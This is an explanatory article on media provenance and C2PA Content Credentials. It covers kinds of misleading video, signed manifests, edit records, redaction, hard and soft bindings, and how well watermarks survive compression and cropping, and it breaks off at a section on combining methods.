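# Media provenance and manipulated video: signed origin and edit records, and the problem of legitimate edits

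## Manipulated video and the idea of a signed history

Media provenance is the history of who or what made a photograph, recording or video, when they made it, and what has happened to it since. A provenance scheme records that history, signs the record cryptographically and attaches it to the file, so that viewers can check where the file came from and which edits its signers reported. The main open standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of technology and media organisations behind it. C2PA calls the records Content Credentials. They can accompany video, still images, audio and documents, and can describe both camera footage and the output of generative AI models.

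A valid record does not establish authenticity, which is whether the media truthfully represents what it appears to show. News editors trim, crop and colour-correct footage every day without changing what it conveys, but people who want to deceive use the same tools.

### How video misleads

Much misleading video is made without AI. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan distinguished deepfakes, in which machine learning alters or generates faces and bodies, from what they named "cheap fakes", which are made with ordinary software or none. Someone might slow a recording down, use a lookalike, or pass off footage of one event as another. In June 2019 the fact-checking column of *The Washington Post* published a guide that sorted misleading video into footage out of context, deceptive edits and deliberate alteration, according to the summary reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New From the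 Washington Post* (2019). In an interview for First Draft's *What’s behind the Washington Post’s guide to manipulated video*, the column's editor, Glenn Kessler, compared the categories to branches of a tree that would grow as new tricks appeared.

AI has since made it useful to split the last of those categories in two, which gives four kinds of misleading video.

Wholly generated footage is made without a camera. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 fact-checks by the British charity Full Fact that involved suspected AI content. It found invented scenes of Israeli strikes on Iran, a mass funeral in Sudan and wildfires in Los Angeles.

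AI alteration starts from a real recording. In a lip-sync deepfake, the forger takes a genuine speech, changes the speaker's mouth movements and adds a synthetic voice. The sound can also be the only false part. Of the 66 videos in the Full Fact sample, 26 had suspect AI elements in the picture alone, 21 in the audio alone and 19 in both. Most of the audio-only videos played an imitation voice, often of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, over slides or muted real footage.

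Simple edits, such as cutting, reordering or slowing footage, need only a basic editing program. Some footage is unedited but has a false caption. Poynter (2023) checked an unedited video of a theatre, which a user had shared with text falsely claiming that "elites" sacrifice children there.

False captions appear to be by far the most common of the four. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined 86,131 video entries from Community Notes, the system through which X users attach corrections to misleading posts. It classed 75.6% as real footage in a misleading context, 12.8% as AI-generated and 9.3% as edited. Keyword rules and an AI model assigned the labels, which agreed with a manual check of a sample in 87% to 91% of cases, depending on the category. The entries cover only videos that volunteers chose to flag, so they are a rough guide to what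 circulates. However, the European Digital Media Observatory's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) found a similarly low share of AI-made or AI-manipulated content in the work of professional fact-checkers, at 210 of 1,361 articles (15%) across all formats.

The AI-generated share is rising, though. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of notes on AI-generated video jumped after the public releases of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. AI-generated videos were also, on average, 1.25 times as common among the 1% of video posts with the most engagement each month as in the whole sample.

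*A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scheme, which sorts more than 2,000 fact-checked videos into five types. Only two types concern changes to the footage: edits that distort the order of events, and digitally made or manipulated imagery. The other three concern words, and cover false titles or speech, text that contradicts the video, and headlines that the video does not support.

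### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture and sound. Most cameras record the date, camera model, exposure and sometimes the location in a format called EXIF. News agencies add captions and credits in another format, IPTC. These fields are ordinary text and numbers. Nothing ties them to the pixels and nobody has signed them, so anyone with a free program can change a date from 2019 to 2026, and the altered file is as well formed as the original. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, therefore distinguishes such metadata from secure provenance metadata, which carries a digital signature that no longer verifies if anyone changes the metadata. C2PA's records are secure in this sense, and they can include a copy of the EXIF and IPTC fields, which the signature then covers too.

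A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself. An encoder makes changes to the content that are too small for most people to notice, and a decoder can read the signal even after someone has altered the file. The signal usually carries a little information about origin or an identifying number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. Visible watermarks, such as a logo in the corner, are easy to remove or forge. In the Full Fact sample, watermarks of some kind turned up in 36 of the 112 cases and gave the strongest evidence of artificial origin. Eighteen came from Google's Gemini, and the fact-checkers could find 13 of those only with Google's detection tool, SynthID.

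Fingerprinting software computes a short code, the fingerprint, from a file's content and searches a database for a match. It adds nothing to the file, and small changes to the content leave the code the same or nearly so. Online platforms use the method to recognise known illegal images. It can also find the provenance record for a copy of a video that has lost it. Two unrelated images can share a fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches.

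### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The security of a signed record rests on three tools that long predate it. Suppose a broadcaster publishes a forty-second clip of a protest.

Its software first runs the clip through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which C2PA allows, always produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing a single frame of the clip changes its hash just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

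The hash alone doesn't protect the clip, because a forger who alters the clip can compute a new hash. So the broadcaster puts the hash in a record with its statements about the clip ("filmed on 3 May", "trimmed") and digitally signs the record with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record.

A viewer still needs to know whose public key it is. An organisation called a certificate authority confirms this by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given holder. The holder is often a camera or an editing program rather than a person or a newsroom. The viewer's checking tool contains a trust list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. If an authority is not on the list, the tool can follow the chain upwards, from the authority to whoever certified it,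 until it reaches one that is. Web browsers and signed PDF documents have relied on the same type of certificate, X.509, for decades (C2PA, 2025). C2PA maintains its own trust list, separate from the browsers' lists.

*Fighting Misinformation with Authenticated C2PA Provenance Metadata* (Earnshaw, Dupras and MacCormack, 2023) describes how the tool reverses the steps when the viewer opens the clip. The tool extracts the record, verifies the signature and its certificate, then recomputes the clip's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks that each statement matches the signed version.

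If a forger repaints a banner in the clip, the clip's hash no longer matches the one in the record. If the forger writes the new hash into the record, the signature no longer matches the record. If the forger signs the changed record with another key, the certificate names another holder or comes from an authority that the tool does not accept. Deleting the record is much less work, and it leaves the tool with nothing to check.

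### What a signed history can expose

How much a signed history helps depends on the kind of misleading video. If the company behind an AI model has built signing into it, the record for a generated clip includes a digital source type, a standard code for how the content was made. A viewer who receives the clip as news footage can look up the code and see that a model generated the clip. But this works only while the record survives, and a forger can choose a model without signing.

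A signature helps with AI alteration of real footage if the original was signed. Changing a politician's lips or voice in a signed recording breaks the hash, which covers both sound and picture. If the editing program writes Content Credentials, it records the change. The same is true of cutting and slowing, but entries for those edits are less informative. An entry showing that an AI tool altered a speaker's mouth is alarming by itself, whereas nearly every clip on the evening news has been trimmed.

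Tamper-proofing helps least against videos with false captions, which made up three quarters of the flagged videos on X. A signed history misses most of these because the footage is intact, the record is valid, and the false claim is in a post outside the file. It can expose some of them, because C2PA allows a record to include when and where a camera captured the footage. A record dated 2019, for example, would show that a clip is not of last night's riot. This works only if the signer included the date and place, which are optional, and the viewer checks them.

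For now, most clips have no record at all. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust such media, and adds that the standard is not meant to create two tiers of media. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, says more firmly that a missing record should not automatically count against a file, since people may withhold information for privacy or lack the technology. The agencies add that the public may come to suspect unsigned media anyway once signing is widespread.

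### An intact record, true statements, a fair account

Cryptography can show whether a signed video's record is intact, but not whether the statements in the record are true or whether the video gives a fair account of events.

A camera whose clock is wrong will sign the wrong date, and every check will still pass. A signer can also lie. Young and colleagues state that valid provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A record can also be incomplete without anyone lying. In an example from C2PA, someone crops a picture in a program that writes no records, and an editor later opens it in a program that does and signs the result. C2PA treats that signer as having implicitly vouched for the crop, although the record may contain no entry for it.

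A video can have a complete and truthful edit record and still be unfair. For example, a speaker in an interview might make a harsh remark and withdraw it in the next sentence. If an editor cuts the second sentence, viewers come away with a false idea of what the speaker said, even if the record lists the trim accurately. Conversely, a bystander's phone video with no record may be the fairest available account of an event.

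The word "authenticity" adds to the confusion because specialists define it differently. The glossary of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines it as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, which covers only intactness. The NSA guidance uses a broader definition that includes verifiable origin, integrity and history, and the absence of deceptive manipulation. Most viewers would take "authentic" to mean that the video shows what really happened, which no signature can guarantee.

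### From signing cameras to C2PA

In 1993, the engineer Gary Friedman proposed a camera that could authenticate its own pictures, and in the 2000s Canon and Nikon sold professional cameras with image-verification functions. The Russian software company ElcomSoft defeated Canon's system in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011 by extracting the secret keys from the cameras. Someone with those keys could make an altered picture pass the manufacturer's own check.

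In 2019 teams from Microsoft, *The New York Times*, the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada formed Project Origin to protect news on its way to the audience. Earnshaw and colleagues, who took part, recall that it seemed more stable and practical to establish who claims to have published a piece of content than to identify fakes. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, led a parallel group, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which worked on the problem for photographers and other creators. The two efforts joined in 2021 to form C2PA, whose participants included the chip designers Arm and Intel, the camera maker Sony and the image-verification company Truepic. C2PA published version 1.0 of its standard in January 2022.

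Before writing the standard, the coalition agreed on guiding principles, one of which was that C2PA's specifications should not include judgements about whether a file's provenance is "good" or "bad". They should establish only that the statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. C2PA's later explainer narrows this further by replacing "good" or "bad" with "true", so the standard does not establish whether a record is accurate, let alone whether the editing was honest. Earnshaw and colleagues consider this restraint a strength, because a scheme that only identifies the publisher implies no verdict on anybody's work. The restraint also means that a checking tool will return the same result for the interview with the missing sentence as for one that an editor trimmed to remove a cough.

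## How a file's origin and edits are recorded

As a file passes from one tool to the next, each tool that supports the C2PA standard adds a manifest, which is a signed bundle of statements about the file as it left that tool. Earlier manifests normally stay in the file, and C2PA calls the latest manifest the active manifest.

Suppose a reporter films 95 seconds of a protest on a camera that signs its footage. A video editor in the newsroom trims the recording to 40 seconds, corrects the colours and exports the clip, then runs it through a separate AI program that removes the grain from the dark picture. Back in the editing program, the editor adds 15 seconds of a bystander's phone video, puts a caption over the opening and exports the result. Just before publication, the newsroom's publishing system deletes the camera's location from the record. If every tool supports C2PA and reports its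 work in detail, the published file contains five manifests. In simplified form, they look like this:

| Tool that signs | First action | Further actions | Earlier files listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Created, by camera capture | None | None |
| Editing program, first export | Opened | Trimmed; colours adjusted | Parent: the camera original |
| AI denoising program | Opened | Enhanced, with AI | Parent: the trimmed clip |
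| Editing program, second export | Opened | Second clip placed; text added | Parent: the denoised clip. Component: the phone video, which has no manifest |
| Publishing system | Opened | Location redacted; published | Parent: the captioned video |

### The camera's manifest

A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a labelled statement. The camera might write one assertion with its model, the time and the location, another with a thumbnail image, and another recording that it created the file. Another assertion contains the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to this particular video data.

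The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the camera signs only the claim. Any change to an assertion would alter its hash, so the signature protects the assertions too. Files store the claim, assertions and signature in a compact binary form. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a readable text version for testing and reports, but verifying that text requires the original file.

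The claim contains two lists of assertions. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, from January 2026, attributes only the assertions on the "created" list to the signer. The "gathered" list is for statements that came from elsewhere, such as a description the reporter typed in. The signature makes tampering with either list detectable.

Under C2PA, the signer vouches for a camera's GPS position if the camera copies it into a created assertion. If the camera writes the position only into the ordinary EXIF fields, the signer is not responsible for it, even though the hash may cover those fields.

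The manifest must also list the actions that a person or program performed on the file. The first action must be either "created" or "opened". C2PA introduced this rule with version 2.1 in September 2024, so older manifests may not show how a file began. In a sample report from C2PA, the signature and all the hashes match, but the manifest still fails, partly because it breaks this rule.

A file is recorded as "created" whether a camera captured it, an AI model generated it, or a person started it as a blank document. In its guidance for developers, C2PA therefore asks for a code, called the digital source type, whenever the new file has any content. Many of these codes come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. C2PA has added others, including one for an empty file.

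### Trimming and colour correction

When the editor opens the recording, the editing program starts a new manifest and records "opened" as the first action. It lists the recording as an ingredient, C2PA's word for an earlier file used to make the current one. The recording is the new clip's parent, meaning someone opened it, changed it and saved the result as another file. The program also copies the camera's manifest into the new clip.

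Edits are listed after the "opened" entry. The standard names many common operations, including cropping, filtering, resizing, converting to another format and adding a watermark, and it has a catch-all, "edited". An entry can include the time of the edit and the program that made it. C2PA removed the field for the person responsible in version 2.0 (January 2024), as part of a wider shift from identifying people to identifying hardware and software.

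The editor may have tried a dozen trims before settling on one. The discarded attempts need not be recorded, because C2PA recommends a new manifest only for a significant event, such as creating or exporting a file. Signing takes computation and sometimes an online connection, and a shorter chain of manifests is easier to check. If the editor had trimmed, denoised, joined and captioned the footage in one program, a single manifest after the camera's could have recorded all of those edits.

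### AI denoising

The denoising program's manifest lists the trimmed clip as the parent and adds an "enhanced" action with a digital source type. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for version 2.4 of the standard, gives three codes for generative AI:

- *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*, for content that a model created entirely, without existing media as its main input
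- *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*, for existing media that someone has augmented, corrected or enhanced with a generative model
- *compositeSynthetic*, for a mix of elements of which at least one is generative AI

A separate code, *humanEdits*, marks changes that a person made.

By these definitions, the denoised clip should get the "composite with" code. But the white paper's sample manifest for a file that someone opened and enhanced with AI uses the code for wholly generated content. Another sample, in which AI removes a tree from the background of a photograph, uses the "composite with" code. A developer who copied the first sample would put the same code on the denoised protest clip as on an AI-generated video of a protest. A platform could still tell the two apart by looking for the "opened" action and the parent, but not from the code alone.

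It is also unclear whether a denoiser belongs under these codes. They refer to generative AI, and many denoisers are trained models that few people would say invent a scene. The white paper lists noise reduction as an example of an AI modification to audio, which suggests that C2PA expects programs to report it, but a program's maker has to decide whether the codes apply.

A program can add more detail in an AI disclosure assertion. The assertion must state the type of model, and can also include the model's name, an identifier for it and the degree of human oversight. The file *ai disclosure assertion.proto* in Google's media provenance code lists three values for oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. These values suit generated content better than edits such as an editor clicking a "denoise" button.

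### Joining the second clip

In the second export, the denoised clip is the parent and the phone video is a component, a file that someone placed into another. C2PA requires a "placed" action for each component. If the phone video had a manifest, the editing program would normally copy that manifest in as well, and the record would branch.

The phone video has no manifest, so the editing program can add a digital source type directly to the video's ingredient entry to declare that it is camera footage. This is only the signer's description of someone else's file. C2PA allows it only for ingredients without a manifest, and a checking tool reports a failure if an entry has both a source type and a link to a manifest.

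The same video could have a different record, because many video editors start with an empty timeline and drag clips into it. The second export's record would then begin with "created" and the code for an empty file, and both clips would be components, with no parent. A record can therefore begin with "created" even when the footage was filmed or generated earlier, so a viewer has to follow the ingredients to find the footage's origin.

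The third relation, input, covers material given to an AI model rather than used in the video itself. If the newsroom had generated an opening graphic with AI, its manifest could list the text prompt, a reference image and the model's settings, including the random number that started the process. Unlike parents and components, inputs need no matching action. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and says that programs should get the writer's consent before including them.

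### Where an edit occurred

An action can also have a field named *changes*, which marks the region of the file that the edit affected. The region can be an area of the picture, a stretch of time, a range of frames, a passage of text, or one track of a video, such as the sound. C2PA gives the example of an AI program that replaces one speaker's face from 32.5 to 47 seconds. The entry combines that time range with a written description and a rectangle that spans 30% of the picture's width and 45% of its height. Software could use the entry to draw a box around the altered face while the video plays.

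The region for the newsroom's caption might be the bottom fifth of the picture for the first six seconds, and the region for the phone footage would be seconds 40 to 55. Percentages are safer than pixels for marking part of the picture because they still mark the same part after someone resizes the video.

The trim is harder to mark because the missing material has no position in the new timeline. C2PA handles this by marking the part of the ingredient that the editor used. The first export could list the camera original as the parent and specify seconds 30 to 70. A viewer would then learn that the editor cut 30 seconds before the clip and 25 after it, but not what happened in them or whether cutting them was fair.

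When an edit affects only part of a file, C2PA recommends recording the edited region in the *changes* field if the program can do so precisely. C2PA acknowledges that some editing tools do not work with clearly defined regions, and leaving the field out does not invalidate the record.

### Redaction and publication

The camera's coordinates might reveal whose balcony the reporter filmed from, so the newsroom wants them out of the public file. C2PA allows a later tool to redact (delete) an assertion in an earlier manifest. The publishing system either removes the assertion or overwrites its contents with zeros, and lists the deletion in its own claim. C2PA strongly recommends also adding a "redacted" action. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers the camera's claim, which the publishing system doesn't change.

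The claim still contains the deleted assertion's label, so viewers can see what type of information was removed and judge whether the deletion seems reasonable. It also still contains the assertion's hash, so someone with a short list of likely locations could in principle rebuild the assertion for each one and look for a matching hash. A camera can make this impractical by adding 16 or 32 bytes of random data to the assertion before hashing it, as long as the redaction also deletes that data.

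Nobody can alter an assertion once it is part of a signed claim, so redaction has to remove the whole assertion. If the camera put the location and the date in one assertion, redacting the location also loses the date, unless the camera recorded the date elsewhere, for example in the "created" action. Losing the date could matter if someone later reposts the clip as footage of a different protest. The newsroom might avoid the problem by using a camera that encrypts the location, which C2PA's guidance permits, so that only people with the key can read it.

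C2PA forbids redacting action lists, which viewers need to understand a file's history, and hard bindings, which they need to check its integrity. But an action list can still be removed indirectly. A tool may redact the ingredient assertion that links one manifest to an earlier one. If nothing else refers to the earlier manifest, the tool must then delete that manifest entirely, including its action list. Someone who redacted the ingredient assertion in the denoising program's manifest would therefore also delete the manifest that lists the trim. Viewers could see that a link was missing, but they couldn't see what it had pointed to.

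Redacting the location does not change the picture or sound, so the publishing system writes an update manifest instead of a standard one. An update manifest has no hard binding of its own. It must name exactly one parent, here the captioned video, whose hash still matches the file. It can record only "opened", "published", "redacted" and edits to metadata, since any other action would imply a change to the content. For the same reason, it cannot contain a new thumbnail.

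A newsroom can keep a detailed record for its own archive and publish a redacted one. C2PA's guidance advises against replacing a file's whole record, but says doing so could be appropriate in some cases, such as when a publisher wants to remove all capture and editing details and leave only its own publishing information. A viewer of the protest video would then see nothing about the trim, the denoising or the phone footage.

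### Required and optional detail

Most of the detail in the newsroom's record is not required. A standard manifest must have a hard binding, the name of the program that produced it, and a list of actions that starts with "created" or "opened". Each action needs a name, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*. For changes made by generative AI, C2PA's white paper also calls for a digital source type, a time and the name of the software. Thumbnails, locations, regions, written descriptions and the times of ordinary edits are optional or recommended.

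The list of actions does not have to be complete either. Since version 2.3, C2PA has recommended that every list include a field named *allActionsIncluded*, which shows whether the list is complete. If a program omits the field, viewers cannot tell whether a short list leaves out actions.

The editing program could therefore describe the first export as "opened, edited" and stay within the rules. C2PA's sample manifest for human changes to an AI-generated image is about as brief, with one "edited" action that lists the program's name and version, a time and the code for human edits. Removing a speck of dust and painting in a different face could produce the same entry.

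### Programs report their own edits

The program that makes the edits also writes the entries describing them, however detailed they are. A checking tool does not compare the pictures before and after an edit, and usually couldn't, because the viewer has only the published video. The camera's hash applies to the 95-second original, which stayed in the newsroom. Viewers therefore have to rely on the editing program's record that the trimmed clip came from that original. When the program opens the original, it can check the original's manifest and store the result in the new clip's manifest.

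A record may be vague even when no one intends to deceive. C2PA's white paper says that programs vary greatly in how much information they have about the file they start from and the edits they apply. An editing program might, for example, record that an outside effects plug-in ran but have no information about what it did to the picture. The white paper also describes programs that prune or summarise a branch of a file's history and keep only key facts, such as the use of AI.

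Responsibility for an entry can also be unclear. Version 2.3 lets programs put actions on the gathered list, so a signed manifest can include an edit that the signer takes no responsibility for. A dishonest program could also record a face replacement as a colour adjustment.

### When one tool does not support the standard

Suppose the denoising program does not support C2PA and exports a plain video file. The editing program can still list this file as the parent of the captioned video, but it has no earlier manifests to copy. The published record therefore starts with the second export and lacks the camera's manifest and the entries for the trim, the colour correction and the denoising. Although a signing camera recorded the footage, the published video has no more evidence of its origin than the bystander's phone video.

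A checking tool reports this as a parent of unknown provenance, not as an error, and the published video can still pass. The editor can supply some of the missing information by declaring a digital source type for the denoised clip, but the camera's signature no longer supports that declaration.

A different denoising program might copy the old manifests into its output without updating them. The hash in the active manifest would no longer match the picture, and a checking tool would report a failure even though the editor had done nothing wrong. The newsroom can catch this before publication and go back to the camera original, but it has less control after publication. According to C2PA's guidance, social media platforms and other services without C2PA support may routinely remove or corrupt a file's metadata, including its manifests. People who watch the protest video there may therefore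 receive none of its five manifests.

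## How the record is attached to the video, and how copying breaks it

A checking tool must be able to tell whether a manifest belongs to the video it came with. The hard binding does this with a hash that no longer matches if anyone changes the data it covers. A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint that a tool can use to find a stored manifest from an altered copy of the video. A manifest can have only one hard binding but any number of soft bindings, including none. The current rules, in C2PA (2026), forbid using a soft binding as a hard one.

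### Hashing a video file

An MP4 file is a series of labelled blocks of data called boxes. One box contains the compressed picture and sound. Others contain information such as the file type and the index a player uses to find each frame.

To make a hard binding, the signing program hashes the whole file except the parts on an exclusion list. The manifest's box has to be on the list because the manifest contains the hash, which can't be computed until the rest of the file has been hashed. A sample list from C2PA also excludes the file type, copy-protection data and timed messages to the player. An entry can exclude a whole box or only some of its bytes. Anything in an excluded region can change without breaking the match, and researchers have found security flaws that involve such changes.

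The program also hashes the position of each top-level box, so that nobody can rearrange the boxes unnoticed. Inserting the manifest would shift the boxes after it, so the program either reserves space beforehand or calculates the manifest's size first and hashes the file with the boxes in their final positions. Deleting the manifest also shifts those boxes, so if a service strips it from an MP4, a copy recovered from elsewhere may no longer match the file, even if the picture and sound are unchanged.

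With a single hash, a player would have to download the whole of a long video before it could check anything. C2PA therefore lets the program divide the picture and sound data into pieces and combine their hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. If there are eight pieces, the program hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, and those in pairs to get two. The manifest can store any row of the tree, such as the row of two.

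To check the fifth piece, the player hashes it and combines the result with the hash of the sixth. It then combines that with the joint hash of the seventh and eighth, and compares the outcome with the second value in the manifest. The player needs two extra hashes but none of the other pieces of video, so viewers can start watching or skip ahead without a delay, as the video-security company Irdeto explains in *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026).

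### Signing a live stream

A broadcaster can't build a Merkle tree for a live stream, because the tree requires the complete file. Streaming services already cut live video into segments, typically one to ten seconds long, and version 2.3 of the standard has the broadcaster hash and sign each segment separately as the stream goes out.

C2PA offers two ways to do this. In the method that uses less bandwidth, the broadcaster puts a manifest in the short opening file that a player loads before the video. The manifest lists session keys, which are temporary public keys for checking the segments. Each segment contains a small signed message with the segment's hash and a sequence number. The player checks the signature against a session key, recomputes the hash and confirms that the number follows the previous one. In a demonstration that Kirk Haller describes, a segment that fails is marked on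 screen while playback continues.

The Streaming Video Technology Alliance (SVTA), an industry group, publishes code for these checks. According to SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, the code stores the last 32 sequence numbers and reports gaps, repeats and segments out of order. The sample code skips any segment that has no signed message. If a forger replaces a signed segment with an unsigned one, the next signed segment will reveal the gap. But an extra unsigned segment between two signed ones leaves the numbering intact, and it could be a forgery or an advertisement. A player therefore needs a rule for what to show viewers while unsigned segments play.

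The other method puts a full manifest in every segment. Each manifest refers to the one before it, forming a chain, and SVTA's *Manifest Box Validation* notes that players then don't need an opening file or session keys. However, full manifests use more bandwidth. In a trial described in Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026), session keys added 0.56% to the bandwidth, whereas earlier work had reported about 5% for full manifests in streams below 1.5 megabits per second.

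Both methods protect the stream only as the broadcaster signed it. If another site re-encodes the segments, their hashes no longer match.

### Why recompression breaks the match

Online platforms usually recompress uploaded videos to save bandwidth and suit different screens. Compression discards detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, which slightly changes the values of individual pixels.

Suppose one dark pixel in the newsroom's protest video has a brightness of 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, and recompression changes it to 9. Nobody would see the difference, but the SHA-256 hash of "10" begins with 4a44dc15, and the hash of "9" begins with 19581e27. A real hard binding covers compressed data instead of brightness values written as text. Any change to that data also changes the hash, and recompression changes data throughout the file.

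The comparison has only two outcomes, match or no match, so the tool can't report that a file is nearly the same. The hard binding fails in the same way whether a forger paints a new slogan on a protester's banner or someone just recompresses the video. C2PA's glossary does distinguish these changes, classing re-encoding and scaling as "non-editorial" and reserving "editorial" for changes that alter the intent or meaning of the content.

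### Finding the record again

Soft bindings are meant for copies that have lost their manifest or no longer match it. Before the final export of the protest video, the newsroom could embed a watermark that contains an identifying number. It would then sign the manifest as usual and put a copy in a manifest repository, a searchable database. When a viewer finds a recompressed copy without a manifest, a checking tool can read the number from the picture and look up the matching manifest in the repository. If an editor recovers a source clip's manifest this way, that can be recorded in the clip's ingredient entry in the new manifest.

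C2PA has published a common interface for these lookups and keeps a list of methods. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counted 53 entries on the list in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks and nine fingerprints.

The identifying number has to be long enough for the size of the repository. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, carries 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different numbers. When Kazempourradi and colleagues assigned numbers at random to 200 recordings, two of them got the same number.

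Because fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, a broadcaster can also register footage it published years ago. The tool looks for the registered fingerprint closest to that of the viewer's copy and accepts it as a match if the difference is below a set threshold. With a looser threshold, the tool recognizes more altered copies but also matches more videos to somebody else's record.

### How well watermarks survive

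Researchers usually measure a watermark's robustness by the share of its bits that a decoder reads correctly after the video has been processed. Guessing would give 50%. Most tests compress the video with H.264, a common format, and use a setting called CRF to control the compression. Higher CRF values mean smaller files and poorer pictures.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested several openly available watermarks on six clips of 2.5 seconds each. At CRF 23, a common default, the decoders for PixelSeal and Video Seal read over 98% of bits correctly on average, but they recovered all 256 bits from only four of the six clips. A lookup that needs the exact number fails if even one bit is wrong. The decoder also sometimes read different bits from the same file on two types of processor, which converted colours differently.

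Strengthening the watermark helps it survive but lowers picture quality. With the strength doubled, PixelSeal's number survived intact in five of the six clips and Video Seal's in all six. However, PixelSeal's score on VMAF, a picture-quality measure that runs to 100, fell from 95.5 to 86.0. Strengthening Video Seal much further made it less robust, probably because compression damages a strong pattern too.

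Error-correcting codes can also repair a few wrong bits. TrustMark is an image watermark that uses one. At its default strength, three of its four versions recovered the full number from all 85 test images after JPEG compression.

Heavier compression damages watermarks more. *COVER* (2026) compares watermarks under 12 settings across four families of compression software. Its own method recovered an average of 93.72% of bits correctly, but only 73.72% in the worst setting, and Video Seal fell towards 50% wherever compression was strong. *SKeDA* (2026), which presents a watermark for AI-generated video, reports about 80% accuracy at CRF 40, a setting that shrank the files to about 1% of their original size. At that accuracy, a 256-bit number would contain about 50 errors.

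A tool that only has to detect a watermark can tolerate more errors than one that has to read an unknown number from it. *SPDMark* (2025) detected its watermark in 94.3% to 100% of altered videos, depending on the thresholds, with no false alarms at the default or stricter settings. Detection could show that a clip came from a particular AI generator, but finding the clip's own manifest requires reading the number.

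Watermarks often survive compression better than cropping, because the decoder relies on the pattern being in a certain position. Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped still images to half their width and height. Video Seal's decoder then read 50.3% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing, and PixelSeal's read 82.6% correctly. WAM's decoder, which estimates which pixels contain the watermark, read 96.4% correctly.

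Changes to timing cause a similar problem in video. The watermark in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) survived conversion from 30 to 24 frames per second on all three test clips, but it did not survive cropping. A variant tied to fixed positions in the frame survived a crop to 90% on all three clips and a crop to 80% on two, but the frame-rate conversion reduced recovery of the watermark to roughly chance. Someone who reposts a video may well make both changes.

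These tests mostly cover ordinary processing. Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best current watermarks, so a missing watermark is weak evidence that a video never had one.

### False matches

A false match gives a video the history of a different one, which may be worse than giving it none. When matching is done by fingerprint, the risk grows with the size of the repository. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds so that an unregistered image would falsely match any one registered image about once in ten million comparisons. At that rate, a collection of 98,985 images would produce about one false match per hundred unregistered images checked, and a collection of ten million would produce about one per unregistered image.

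At this threshold, the best fingerprinting methods still recognised up to 75.5% of altered images. The best method licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0%. Most of the false matches came from near-copies in a product catalogue. News footage could cause the same problem, since several camera crews often film the same press conference from almost the same spot.

Watermark readers make false matches too. TrustMark's detector reported a valid watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. The false matches disappeared when the researchers instead required at least 74 of the 100 bits to agree with a number they already expected. But a viewer with an unknown clip has no expected number, and a tool that compares the clip's bits with every number in a repository has more chances to make a false match.

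For video, none of the watermarks tested produced a false match, but the test included only six unmarked clips, so the true rate of false matches could be as high as 46%. The argument for a low rate is theoretical. If unmarked video decodes to random bits, the chance of matching a given 256-bit number closely enough is below one in a million.

Using watermarks and fingerprints together helps, but in the image tests at least one of these soft bindings worked for only 69% of altered copies. For video, checking for a known watermark worked on more copies than fingerprinting did. Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprinting. Embedding one shifted the fingerprint produced by ISCC, an open international standard, past its match threshold for 62% of images. A repository that held only the fingerprint of the unmarked original could then fail to recognise the published version.

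### Strict and tolerant bindings

A binding strict enough to catch any tampering also fails when a platform recompresses the video, but one that survives recompression can also survive a material edit. If a forger repaints the banner in the protest video, the watermark in the rest of the picture may still lead to the newsroom's manifest. If someone cuts the sentence in which an interviewee withdraws a remark, the remaining frames still contain the watermark. In both cases the tool retrieves a genuine record of the published version, which a viewer could easily mistake for a record of the altered copy.

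Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this, because how much the pixels change is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Recompression alters almost every pixel slightly, while a new slogan on the banner might alter 1% of them. A crop that removes a tenth of the frame could cut out empty sky or the police officer at the edge of the scene. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* treats it as a policy question whether a checking tool should accept a visibly cropped frame at all.

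Fragile watermarks break after mild changes, so they have the same problem as the hard binding. Some researchers are trying to build watermarks that survive only chosen kinds of edit.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Each method fails in different circumstances, so a tool could check all three and compare the results. Young and colleagues worked through what such a tool might find under favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the media on secure servers and keeps databases that link every watermark and fingerprint to its manifest.

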